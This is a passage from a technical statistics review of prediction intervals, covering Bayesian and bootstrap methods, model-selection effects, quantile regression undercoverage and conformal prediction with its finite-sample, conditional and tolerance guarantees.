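A Bayesian forecaster allows for estimation error by averaging the model's predictions over a posterior distribution for the parameters instead of plugging in one estimate. With a normal model and a prior density proportional to 1/σ, this gives the t interval. Tian and colleagues prove that the same prior gives exact coverage at every n for any family formed by shifting and stretching a known shape, provided the data come from that family.

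Cella and Martin examined a prior that does not commit to a family. A Dirichlet process prior is a probability distribution over distributions, centred on a guess that the forecaster supplies. They used a standard normal guess and gave it the weight of one observation. The predictive distribution for the next value then puts weight 1/(n + 1) on the standard normal and 1/(n + 1) on each past value. The 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. From 5,000 data sets in each setting, they reported these coverages:

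| n | Normal, variance 0.5 | Cauchy | Skew normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.3% | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| 30 | 91.6% | 82.1% | 84.7% |
| 40 | 92.1% | 85.4% | 90.6% |

One paper concludes that even a very flexible model does not give coverage of at least 90% for every sample size and every distribution. Coverage is lowest at each sample size for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

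The conclusion that the interval falls short of 90% coverage at n = 30 is right, but the reported figures do not fit the method as described. At n = 30 each past value has weight 1/31, or 3.2%, so the smallest value alone does not reach 5%. The normal part could supply the rest before the second-smallest value only if that value were above about 0.13, which almost never happens with 30 draws from any of these distributions. The interval therefore runs from the second-smallest value to the second-largest and contains 27 of the 31 equally likely places for the next value. Its coverage is 27/31, or 87.1%, for all three distributions, whereas the reported values range from 82.1% to 91.6%. With 5,000 data sets, chance accounts for only about half a percentage point either way. The table is therefore not good evidence of how much the shortfall depends on the distribution.

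### Wrong models and selected models

Hong treats misspecification, where the true distribution lies outside the assumed family, as a problem of model-based prediction separate from the lack of finite-sample validity. As the sample grows, the estimates approach some member of the wrong family, and the coverage error approaches a value that may not be zero, as with the t interval for exponential data. An insurer can sometimes see that a model is wrong, for instance when a linear model allows negative claims, but can never be certain that a model is right.

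Bootstrapping residuals removes the assumption of normal errors but keeps the rest of the model. Beyaztas and Shang study series with a few outliers. An outlier distorts the estimated coefficients and leaves a very large residual, which resampling carries into the simulated futures. Beyaztas and Shang therefore give outliers less weight in both the fit and the resampling. *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) starts from a simple model that may be wrong and uses the data to tune its predictive distribution. The tuning is meant to ensure that a set with probability 1 − α under the tuned distribution has coverage of at least 1 − α, though the method achieves this only approximately.

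Hong's other problem is the selection effect, which can arise even when one of the candidate models is correct. Forecasters often let the data choose the variables in a regression and then compute an interval as if they had fixed the variables in advance. A common rule is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which picks the set of variables with the smallest value of

n × log(sum of squared errors) + 2 × (number of variables).

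AIC selects an irrelevant variable when including it happens to reduce the squared errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2017), in *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments*, prove that when AIC selects all the true variables and some irrelevant ones, the estimated error variance is smaller than the estimate from the true model, provided the sample size n is much larger than the number of candidate variables. The usual degrees-of-freedom correction does not prevent this, because it accounts for the number of variables selected but not for the search that selected them.

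In one simulation with 50 observations and ten candidate variables, three of which mattered, AIC kept the three true variables in all 1,000 data sets. When it also added others, the estimated standard deviation from the true model was on average 1.06 times the one from the selected model. A nominal 95% confidence interval for the mean response had coverage of only about 86%. A prediction interval should lose less coverage, since most of its width allows for the noise in the new outcome. Shrinking a normal 95% prediction interval by a factor of 1.06 lowers its coverage to about 93.5%.

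The textbook interval formula makes no allowance for model selection, but corrections exist for both confidence and prediction intervals. In *Valid inference for regression with best subset selection* (2023), adjusting for selection by AIC raised the average coverage of confidence intervals from 88.3% to 93.6% in a small-sample simulation. *Conditional predictive inference post model selection* (2009) constructs post-selection prediction intervals whose actual coverage is reasonably close to the nominal level.

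### Quantile regression and the number of parameters

Quantile regression estimates a percentile of the outcome directly, without a model for the errors. To fit a 90% upper limit as a linear function of d features, the forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimise a loss in which each unit by which an outcome exceeds the limit counts nine times as much as each unit by which it falls below. For fixed d, the coverage tends to 90% as n grows.

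Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, consider what happens when d is not negligible compared with n. They assume normally distributed features, a correct linear model and errors with a smooth density, and let d and n grow together with a small fixed ratio. For a target level τ above one half, the coverage tends to approximately

τ − (τ − ½) × d/n.

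With τ = 0.9 and ten observations per feature, this limit is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is below 90% even though the model is correct and there are far more observations than parameters. Both limits are correct, and a forecaster with 300 observations and 30 features has to decide which one better describes the problem.

The formula does not involve the error distribution, which is surprising but easy to check. Write f for the density of the errors at their τ-quantile and f′ for its slope there. The classical variance of the estimated slopes, combined with the curvature effect described earlier, changes the coverage by

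τ(1 − τ)f′/(2f²) × d/n.

The expression that Bai and colleagues derive for the error in the intercept changes it by

−τ(1 − τ)f′/(2f²) × d/n − (τ − ½) × d/n.

The terms with f cancel in the sum. For normal errors and ten observations per feature, the slopes account for about 3.3 of the four points lost and the intercept for 0.7.

Simulations agree with the result. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) fitted 90% upper limits to 300 observations from a correctly specified linear model. With one feature, the miss rate was close to the 10% target. The bias was visible with 15 and 30 features, where the formula predicts miss rates of 12% and 14%. With 90 features, the miss rate was more than twice the target, and the formula predicts 22%.

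On six real data sets, Bai and colleagues found little undercoverage for linear models, mostly because d/n was small. The exception was a data set on crime in US communities, with 100 features and 1,599 training cases. Coverage there was 88.6%, give or take 1.5 points between runs, against the 87.5% predicted by the linear formula. Neural networks did much worse, and one with 512 units per layer had coverage of 63.1% on the same data. The linear formula does not apply to such networks, but a related theorem is consistent with their undercoverage. When a linear model has many more features than observations and the errors are symmetric, fitting by gradient descent leads to coverage near 50%, whatever the nominal level.

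Within its range, the formula also suggests a correction. Solving it for the level that restores 90% coverage gives (τ − d/2n)/(1 − d/n), or 94.4% with ten observations per feature. Gibbs and colleagues avoid relying on the linear model. They refit the limits with each case left out in turn, then choose the level at which these limits cover 90% of the left-out cases. In their simulations this worked for d/n up to about 0.1. At higher ratios, coverage was still too low even with the level close to 100%, so they added a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. Their theorems are also asymptotic, showing that the corrected coverage approaches 90% as d and n grow in proportion.

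## How ranks give coverage at every sample size

The correction by Gibbs and colleagues is only asymptotic, but a forecaster can get at least 90% coverage at every sample size by setting some past cases aside and ranking the errors on them. This works for any distribution, even if the fitted model is poor.

### The rank of the next score

A nonconformity score is a number that measures how badly an observation fits a prediction, such as the absolute forecast error. Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the scores of n past cases and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the next one. Suppose that these n + 1 scores are exchangeable and that no two are equal. Sort all of them from smallest to largest, and let R be the place of Sₙ₊₁ in the order. Since every order is equally likely,

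Pr(R = j) = 1/(n + 1) for j = 1, …, n + 1.

Now let S₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest of the n past scores. If R is at most k, then at most k − 1 past scores lie below the new one, so the new score is below S₍ₖ₎. If R is greater than k, at least k past scores lie below the new one, so it is above S₍ₖ₎. Therefore

Pr(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ S₍ₖ₎) = Pr(R ≤ k) = k/(n + 1).

This argument does not depend on the distribution of the scores. Ties can raise the coverage probability but cannot lower it, because at least k of the n + 1 scores are always no larger than the k-th smallest of them. The new score is as likely as any other to be among these, and S₍ₖ₎ is never below that k-th smallest score.

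The same counting works for two-sided intervals. The next value falls between the l-th and r-th smallest past values with probability (r − l)/(n + 1). The smallest and largest of Czuber's nineteen counts are 10 and 22, so the interval from 10 to 22 has a nominal level of 18/20, or 90%, with no assumption that the counts are normal.

Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, credit intervals of this kind to S. S. Wilks in 1941 and to Fligner and Wolfe in 1976. Wilks also had a result for intervals that extend a multiple of the standard deviation on either side of the sample average, and Proschan later wrote out the details of its proof. The result concerns the share of the population inside the interval, averaged over repeated samples. That average is the coverage, because the next value is drawn from the same population.

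### Split conformal prediction

Wilks's intervals use past outcomes and ignore features. Split conformal prediction applies the rank argument to the errors of a forecaster, which may use any features and any model. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and others. It takes four steps:

1. Fit a forecaster on one part of the past data.
2. Compute the scores of the n remaining cases, the calibration data.
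3. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new case, return every value whose score would be at most q.

If the score is the absolute error, the region is the forecast plus or minus q.

Suppose a workshop has fitted a formula for the hours that a repair will take. On 19 further repairs, its absolute errors in hours, sorted, were

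0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.3, 6.8.

For a 90% region, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 4.3 hours. If the formula predicts 12 hours for the next repair, the region runs from 7.7 to 16.3 hours. Its coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Of the 19 calibration outcomes, 18 (94.7%) fall within 4.3 hours of their predictions. This share has to be slightly above 90% because q comes from the calibration outcomes and not from the new one.

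With a twentieth calibration repair, the rank would be ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19 and the coverage would be 19/21, or 90.5%. The ordinary 90th percentile of twenty errors is the 18th smallest, which gives 18/21, or 85.7%. Rounding up 0.9(n + 1) instead of 0.9n removes this shortfall, which was described earlier for the percentile method.

The 19 calibration repairs and the new one must be exchangeable given the data used to fit the formula. Given those data, the formula is a fixed rule that treats all twenty repairs alike, so their scores are exchangeable too. This is true even if the formula predicts badly, although its large errors then make the region wide. The argument fails if repairs are getting longer from month to month, a difficulty that most time series share.

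Other scores change the region's shape without changing its coverage. Dividing each error by an estimate of the typical error for cases with similar features gives intervals that are wider where the outcome is harder to predict. For an upper limit from quantile regression, the score can be the outcome minus the fitted limit, and the forecaster moves the limit by the k-th smallest score, which may be negative. In the earlier example with 300 observations and 30 features, the formula of Bai and colleagues predicts 86% coverage instead of 90%. A forecaster could fit the limit on 201 of those observations and calibrate it on the other 99. Fitting on fewer cases lowers the unadjusted limit's coverage to about 84%, but the adjustment raises it to 90/100, or exactly 90% if there are no ties.

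### How far coverage can exceed the nominal level

When no two scores are equal, the coverage of split conformal prediction is exactly

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1),

which is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). At 90% it equals the nominal level for n = 9, 19, 29 and so on, and is slightly higher in between. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*, proved the upper bound for scores with a continuous joint distribution, which rules out ties.

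Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga use this bound in *Conformal Prediction Tools in R* to choose the size of the calibration data. A nominal 90% region needs 99 calibration cases to guarantee coverage of at most 91%. They state the bound for all exchangeable data, but it can fail when scores are tied. If a forecaster is always exactly right, every score is zero and the coverage is 100%, above the bound of 95% at n = 19. Rainfall forecasts in a dry climate come close to this, since both forecast and outcome are zero on most days. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for ties by adding to the bound the probability that the new score equals one of the past scores. Breaking ties at random restores the original bound.

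The lower bound needs no such condition, so ties threaten only the claim that the region is not too cautious.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data has a cost. A manufacturer with thirty past warranty periods who calibrates on nineteen has eleven left for fitting. Full conformal prediction, the older method, uses every case for both purposes. For each candidate value y of the next outcome, the forecaster

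1. adds the new case to the past data as if its outcome were y,
2. refits the model to all n + 1 cases,
3. computes all n + 1 scores from the refitted model, and
4. keeps y if its score is at most the k-th smallest of the other n, with k as before.

In a small example without features, the past values are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the model is the average of these and a candidate value y, and the score is the distance from that average. At the 80% level k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the method excludes y only if it is farther from the average than all four past values. With y = 6 the average is 3.6, and the region includes 6 because it is 2.4 from the average while the value 1 is 2.6 away. With y = 7 the average is 3.8 and these distances become 3.2 and 2.8, so the region excludes 7. The two distances are equal at y = 19/3, and by symmetry the region runs from −1/3 to 19/3.

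The region contains the true outcome exactly when the candidate equal to that outcome passes the test, so refitting the model for other candidates does not affect coverage. For the true candidate, the model is fitted to the n + 1 actual cases and treats the new case like the rest, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. This requires a model that does not depend on the order of the cases, such as an average, which rules out forecasts that give more weight to recent cases.

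### The fewest cases that give a finite region

The rank k cannot exceed n, because there are only n past scores. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Below that number, the method treats the missing score as infinite and returns every possible value. An interval needs at least 2/α − 1 cases to guarantee that the outcome falls below it with probability at most α/2 and above it with probability at most α/2.

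| Nominal level | Cases for a finite region | Cases with a guarantee for each tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |
| 99.5% | 199 | 399 |

At the minimum sample size, q is the largest past score, so a single large error determines the region's width. One repair would make the workshop's 95% region 12 ± 6.8 hours.

A different use of the scores can't lower the minimum. Randomly shuffling any n + 1 values makes them exchangeable. Suppose a rule ignores the order of the past data and has 90% coverage for every exchangeable sequence. Then at least 90% of the n + 1 values must each lie in the region that the rule builds from the other n. If n + 1 is less than ten, 90% of n + 1 is more than n, so all the values must. This is true for any n + 1 values, so the region built from n past values must contain every possible next value. The same limit applies to the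 retailer's rule with the joker, which always adds the joker when there are eight orders or fewer because the ratio (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1) is then always above 10%.

Randomizing avoids this problem, though not very usefully. With five past cases, a forecaster could use the largest score as the bound with probability 60% and return the whole line otherwise. The coverage is 1 − 0.6/6, or 90%. Fisher's interval is finite from two observations, but it relies on a normal distribution to describe values beyond the largest one seen.

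Hong avoids infinite regions by capping the rank. The formula is

r = min{n, ⌊(n + 1)(1 − α)⌋ + 1},

where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and Hong describes the resulting upper limit as finite-sample valid for all n. At the 90% level with five cases, the formula gives r = min{5, 6} = 5, and the largest of five past values has coverage of only 5/6, or 83.3%. With eight cases the coverage is 8/9, or 88.9%. From nine cases on, the cap does no harm. Hong's simulations use 50 past cases, where r = 46 and the coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%, so they could not have revealed the problem. Hong and Nasreddine state the correct condition, that the region is the whole line when (n + 1)α is below 1, and they require larger samples in the theorems that follow.

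### Losing the guarantee in practice

Several common shortcuts break the rank argument, and the resulting regions look no different from valid ones.

The simplest mistake is to be off by one in the count. A candidate's p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores, including its own, that are at least as large as its own, and the region contains the candidates whose p-value exceeds α. Diaz-Martinez and colleagues give a formula for the split method that leaves the candidate's own score out of the numerator. With 19 calibration cases, this lowers the rank from 18 to 17 and the coverage from 90% to 85%. They give the correct rank elsewhere in the article. Hong's suggested ranks for a two-sided interval contain a similar error. For 90% coverage at n = 19, they are the 2nd and the 18th, which give 16/20, or 80%, and so fail the condition that Hong states alongside them. An error of one matters little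 with thousands of cases, but forecasters most need the guarantee when samples are small.

Reusing the training data for calibration does more damage. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from fitted errors, which tend to be too small, "can grossly undercover". In the example with the values 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the largest distance from it is 2, so reusing the data gives an interval from 1 to 5, which is 60% as long as the full conformal region.

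For least squares with d normally distributed features and normal errors, the loss has a simple approximation when n is large. Fitted errors are smaller than the true errors by a factor of √(1 − d/n), and errors on new cases are larger by the same factor. A nominal 90% interval then has coverage of about

P(|Z| ≤ 1.645 × (1 − d/n)),

where Z is standard normal. This is 86% with ten cases per feature and 59% with two. A model flexible enough to pass through every training point has fitted errors of zero, and its interval has no width at all.

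Choosing the score after seeing the calibration results is harder to notice. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a problem in which a forecaster computes split conformal regions for two models and reports the one whose model had the smaller squared error on the calibration data. Each region is valid on its own, but the reported one may not be, because the choice favours whichever model was lucky on those cases. Under a similar rule, an analyst compares equally good forecasters with independent errors and picks the one with the narrowest 90% region on 19 calibration cases. Coverage then falls to 86.4% with two forecasters and to about 78% with ten. Real forecasters tend to miss the same cases, so the loss would usually be smaller. Making the choice on the training data, or on a third set of cases, avoids the loss.

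Full conformal prediction calls for refitting the model for every real number y, which nobody can do. The usual practice is to test a grid of values and fill in the gaps around those that pass. Hong, and Hong and Nasreddine, object that the result is not the conformal region and does not inherit its guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues agree that the guarantee is lost but report that the practice generally works well. The guarantee is lost because the past cases enter the fit with their exact outcomes, whereas the new case enters only with grid values, so the true outcome is almost never tested.

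The grid region can have zero coverage in an extreme case. Suppose the outcome always equals a feature x with a continuous distribution, and the score is |y − x|. Every past score is then zero, and with at least nine past cases the exact 90% region contains only the correct value. The grid region includes a grid point only if that point equals x, which has probability zero, so the grid region is empty however fine the grid.

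Also rounding the past outcomes to the grid whenever the model is fitted restores the symmetry and the guarantee. The forecaster then needs only one fit per grid point, but a coarse grid makes the model less accurate. Any region certain to contain the conformal region is also valid, since enlarging a region cannot lower its coverage. Some models, such as least squares, ridge regression and nearest-neighbour averages, need no grid. Their predictions are all linear functions of the candidate y, so the forecaster can solve for the ends of the region, as in the example with four values.

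The split method needs neither a grid nor refitting, so Hong goes too far in concluding from the grid problem that existing conformal intervals for regression cannot be determined exactly in practice. Hong and Nasreddine acknowledge that the split method always gives an interval that is valid in finite samples.

### Valid regions can be useless

A rule can ignore the data and return the whole line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α at every sample size and for every distribution, exchangeable or not, but its regions contain no information about the outcome.

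Practical methods can also have the same coverage but very different widths. Hong simulated insurance claims that depended on three features, with 50 past claims in each of 3,000 samples, and compared four intervals. Three were built by subtracting a chosen function of the features from each claim, using ranks to set an upper limit for the remainder, and adding the function back. The fourth ignored the features. All four had simulated coverage of 90%. Hong compared their average lengths with that of the shortest fixed interval from zero that has 90% coverage. The ratio was 0.62 with a linear function, 0.99 with a logarithmic one, 1.71 with a quadratic one, and 1.06 for the interval that ignored the features.

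Hong and Nasreddine found a larger gap with 100 past cases and an outcome equal to the sum of two features and noise. A split conformal interval based on least squares had an average length of 2.18 and coverage of 90%. Their own full conformal interval had an average length of 6.16 and coverage of 92%. Its score depends only on the square of the outcome, so the interval is centred on zero whatever the features. The best interval that ignores the features would have a length of 6.07, and one based on the true model would have a length of 2.08. The full conformal interval therefore made almost no use of the features, even though it used all the data.

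In Hong and Nasreddine's second simulation, where the outcome was not linear in the features, the two-sided split interval was shorter on average than those from the full method and Hong's subtraction method. For lower limits, the full method came closer to the split method than the subtraction method did, while for upper limits, both the full and subtraction methods were tighter than the split method. The best score therefore depends on the data and the kind of limit. They also prove that no distribution-free valid interval has the shortest mean length, because for any positive length, data with a small enough spread give a shorter interval. This rules out a single minimum length for all distributions, but it does not settle whether one method could be the shortest on each of them.

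### Can another method do better?

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that ignores the order of the past cases and has coverage of at least 1 − α for every exchangeable sequence is identical to full conformal prediction with some score. A forecaster who finds a conformal region too wide therefore cannot switch to a different kind of method with the same guarantee unless that method uses the order of the past cases. *On-line predictive linear regression* contains an earlier result of this type, that for any valid method that ignores order, some conformal method is at least as accurate.

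The proof uses a score based on any given valid method. A case scores 0 if the method, applied to all the other cases, covers it, and 1 if the method misses it. By the shuffling argument, at least a share 1 − α of any n + 1 cases must score 0. A candidate y therefore passes the conformal test exactly when its own score is 0, meaning that the original method would have included it.

The only way to improve such a method is therefore to choose a better score. The theorem still allows a wide range of methods, because the score can be almost anything. It does not cover methods that depend on the order of the cases, including versions of conformal prediction that give some past cases more weight.

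A forecaster with independent draws also does not need validity for every exchangeable sequence. Vovk (2025), in *Set and functional prediction*, notes that many non-conformal methods are valid for independent draws and asks whether any of them has a significant advantage. Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman had already shown that conformal prediction is universal in this setting too, but they used a theory whose statements contain unspecified constants. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, removes those constants and shows that a forecaster can convert any method that is valid for independent draws into a conformal one without losing much predictive efficiency.

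In a small sample, assuming independence rather than only exchangeability can make a noticeable difference. Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1, and a rule predicts 0 if all n past outcomes were 0 and otherwise allows both values. The rule misses only when n zeros are followed by a 1. If the draws are independent and each is 1 with probability p, the probability of a miss is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 8.2% when n = 4. The rule is therefore valid at the 90% level for independent draws with four past cases. It is not valid for every exchangeable sequence. If exactly one of the five outcomes is a 1, and its position is random, the rule misses with probability 20%. A conformal method needs nine past cases before it can exclude any value at the 90% level.

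## What the stated probability averages over

The 90% coverage that a conformal region guarantees is an average, and coverage can differ greatly between kinds of cases. Suppose half of a workshop's repairs are on pumps and half on motors. The absolute errors of its formula for predicting repair times are spread evenly between 0 and 4 hours for pumps, and between 0 and 5 hours for motors. An interval of the prediction plus or minus 4 hours then contains the true time for every pump but for only 80% of the motors, so its coverage over all repairs is 90%.

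The average coverage would also be 90% if half of all possible calibration samples led to a region with 100% coverage and the other half to one with 80%. The workshop has only one sample, though, so its region would have either 100% or 80% coverage.

Write Dₙ for the past data and Xₙ₊₁ for the new case's features. There are then three kinds of coverage:

| Coverage | Definition | What it averages over |
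|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ) | Past data, new features and outcome |
| Data-conditional | Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ given Dₙ) | New features and outcome |
| Feature-conditional | Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ given Xₙ₊₁ = x) | Past data and outcome |

The finite-sample guarantees described so far are marginal. Marginal coverage of at least 90% does not imply coverage of at least 90% for every data set or for every value of the features, although either of those would imply the marginal guarantee. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% marginal coverage,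 as long as such patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

### The coverage of the region in hand

For split conformal prediction with independent cases, the distribution of the data-conditional coverage has an exact formula. Treat the fitted forecaster as fixed, and let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. If the scores are continuous, then F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The region contains the new outcome when the new score is at most S₍ₖ₎, so its coverage given the data is F(S₍ₖ₎). This is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution with

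mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The mean is the marginal coverage from the rank argument. For a 90% region the law gives these figures:

| Calibration cases | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Level that coverage falls below one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 42% | 77% |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 46% | 84.7% |
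| 999 | 900 | 0.95 points | 49% | 88.4% |

A workshop with 19 calibration repairs has a valid 90% method, but there is a 42% chance that its region covers fewer than 90% of future repairs, and an 8% chance that it covers fewer than 80%. With more calibration data, the marginal coverage stays at 90%, but the coverage of individual regions varies less around that figure. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when scores are tied, the coverage is at least as high, in distribution, as the Beta law implies.

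This result requires independent cases, whereas marginal coverage required only exchangeability. Suppose a forecaster has drawn 99 tiles without replacement from a bag of 100 tiles with different known numbers. The draws are exchangeable, and a 90% region based on ranks has marginal coverage of exactly 90%. But the 99 tiles determine the last one, so the coverage given the data is 100% for nine-tenths of the possible samples and zero for the rest.

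Full conformal prediction does not guarantee good data-conditional coverage, even with independent cases. For any distribution with continuous features, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which the coverage given the data is zero with probability close to α in large samples. The score uses the features to assign each case a whole number from 0 to n − 1, all equally likely. A case scores 1 if the sum of the other cases' numbers has a remainder below roughly αn when divided by n, and 0 otherwise. For a new case, the other cases are the past data, so the past data alone determine its score. With α = 0.1, about 10% of data sets give every possible new case a score of 1. At least 90% of the past cases in those data sets usually score 0, so the region excludes every possible new case. Nobody would choose this score in practice. The example rules out only a guarantee that holds for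 all scores, and Angelopoulos and colleagues expect that ordinary scores will often behave well.

### Tolerance regions

A manufacturer that prints one upper limit in a manual and applies it to thousands of units cares about the coverage of that limit, not about the average over limits it might have printed. A tolerance region addresses this need by adding a confidence level to the coverage. It satisfies

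Pr(data-conditional coverage ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the past data. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the region covers at least 90% of future cases with 95% confidence.

The Beta law shows how many cases this takes. The most cautious finite limit is the largest of the n past scores. Its coverage is below 1 − α only if all n scores fall in the lowest 1 − α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ for continuous scores. The smallest sufficient sample is therefore the first n for which (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ:

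| Coverage | Cases for a finite region with marginal coverage | Cases for a tolerance region with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

The figure of 59 also appears in a rule for nuclear safety calculations. With more data than the minimum, the forecaster can use a lower rank. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a forecaster with 99 cases uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises the marginal coverage to 95%. With 999 cases the rank is about 915, so the added confidence raises marginal coverage by about 1.5 percentage points.

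Vovk derives the same guarantee from the binomial distribution and also shows that the chance of a region's error rate exceeding its nominal value by more than Δ is at most e^(−2nΔ²). This bound is simple to use but crude. For n = 99 and Δ = 0.05, it is 61%, while the exact chance from the Beta law is 6%. A forecaster who wanted 90% coverage with 95% confidence would need more than 150 calibration cases using the bound, but only 29 using the exact law.

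### Bootstrap intervals given the data

In *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, Zhang and Politis (2021) study the coverage of bootstrap intervals given the data. They argue that this is the natural measure because a forecaster has already seen the data when making the forecast. They consider linear regression with a fixed number of features, independent errors from an unknown distribution, and a new case whose features are fixed. The standard residual bootstrap, which resamples fitted residuals, is asymptotically valid here, but the chance that its coverage given the data is below the nominal level tends to 50% as the sample grows.

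The coverage given the data differs from the nominal 95% by a random amount of order 1/√n, whose distribution approaches a normal centred on zero. Any systematic shortfall shrinks faster, so as n grows the coverage approaches 95% but is about equally likely to be above or below it.

Even an exact method can have this problem. In the simpler case where the errors are normal with a known variance, the textbook interval has marginal coverage of exactly 95%, but Zhang and Politis calculate that its coverage given the data reaches 95% in only about 68% of samples. The interval is slightly wider than it would be if the regression line were known, but the extra width is enough only when the estimated line is within one standard error of the true line at the new case.

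Their correction turns the bootstrap interval into an approximate tolerance interval. After finding the usual 95% bootstrap limit for the absolute forecast error, the forecaster generates more artificial data sets and measures how far that limit's coverage falls short of 95% in each. If 85% of these shortfalls are at most 2 percentage points, the forecaster uses the 97% bootstrap limit instead. The coverage given the data still tends to 95%, and the chance that it is at least 95% tends to the chosen 85%.

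In simulations with 15 coefficients and normal errors, coverage given the data reached 95% in these shares of samples, where the corrected methods aimed for 85%:

| n | Residual bootstrap | Corrected, fitted residuals | Corrected, predictive residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.3% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 19.3% | 90.9% | 99.7% |
| 400 | 34.4% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| 1,600 | 44.3% | 84.4% | 90.2% |

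At n = 50, the standard interval undercovered in about 86% of samples, much worse than the limiting 50%. The correction overshot at that sample size, and with fitted residuals, three-quarters of the corrected intervals had coverage above 98%. With heavier-tailed Laplace errors, the version with fitted residuals fell slightly short of its target at most sample sizes.

As with the bootstrap, the chance of undercoverage under the Beta law approaches one half as n grows. But for split conformal prediction with independent cases and continuous scores, this chance is below one half at every n, and the forecaster can calculate it exactly and reduce it by choosing a higher rank. For the bootstrap, the 50% figure and the correction both hold only in the limit. However, the Beta law averages over the new case's features, while Zhang and Politis fix them. In their simulations at n = 1,600, split conformal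 intervals reached 95% coverage for the chosen new case in only 42.6% of samples.

How much this matters depends on how the forecaster uses the region. If the forecaster collects fresh data for every forecast, the share of outcomes that fall inside the regions will approach the marginal coverage in the long run. A forecaster who calibrates once and then makes 10,000 forecasts will instead see a share close to the coverage of that single region, with some chance variation.

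### Guarantees for groups

The workshop can fix its problem with motors by calibrating pumps and motors separately. It sets each limit by ranking only the errors for that kind of repair. Once we know which cases are motors, those cases are still exchangeable with one another, so the rank argument applies within the group. The same holds for pumps. This gives coverage of at least 90% for each kind of repair at every sample size. As the amount of data grows, the limits approach 3.6 hours for pumps and 4.5 hours for motors. Their average is 4.05 hours, slightly more than the shared limit of 4 hours.

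Vovk shows that the groups can also depend on the outcome. A spam filter can then have separate guarantees for spam and for genuine email, with a stricter level for genuine email because losing it does more harm than letting spam through.

A 90% region is finite only for groups with at least nine calibration cases of their own. The workshop's 19 repairs would barely be enough for two groups, and the limit for each group would be its largest error. If 1,000 cases are spread at random over 100 equally likely groups, about a third of the groups will have fewer than nine cases, and the region for those groups will be the whole line.

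Groups may also overlap, as when a patient belongs to one group by age and another by sex. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* handles this by computing a limit, at a slightly raised level, for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case, and using the widest. The guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the intervals are only useful if the collection is simple enough, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Balls in a space of d features have VC dimension d + 1. If each group must hold at least a share δ of the population, the intervals are close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is far below δn/log²n.

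### Why continuous features rule out the full guarantee

A patient might want a guarantee for people with exactly the same age, weight and blood pressure, not for a broad group. If these features are continuous, the past data contain no patient who matches exactly. A forecaster can still assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, but a distribution-free guarantee has to hold without that assumption.

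Vovk and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that this makes the guarantee useless. Suppose that at some sample size n a method satisfies

Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ given Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution and almost every x. Then its regions have infinite expected length whenever the features are continuous and the outcome is a real number.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Take any distribution P with continuous features, any feature value x and any outcome y, however absurd. Define a second distribution P′ that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. The argument then has four steps:

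1. Under P′, a case with features x has outcome y with certainty, because P itself produces x with probability zero.
2. The guarantee also covers P′, so under P′ the region at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
3. A sample of n cases from P′ differs from a sample from P only if the special pair appears in it, which has probability at most nε. Under P, the region at x therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
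4. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 1 − α.

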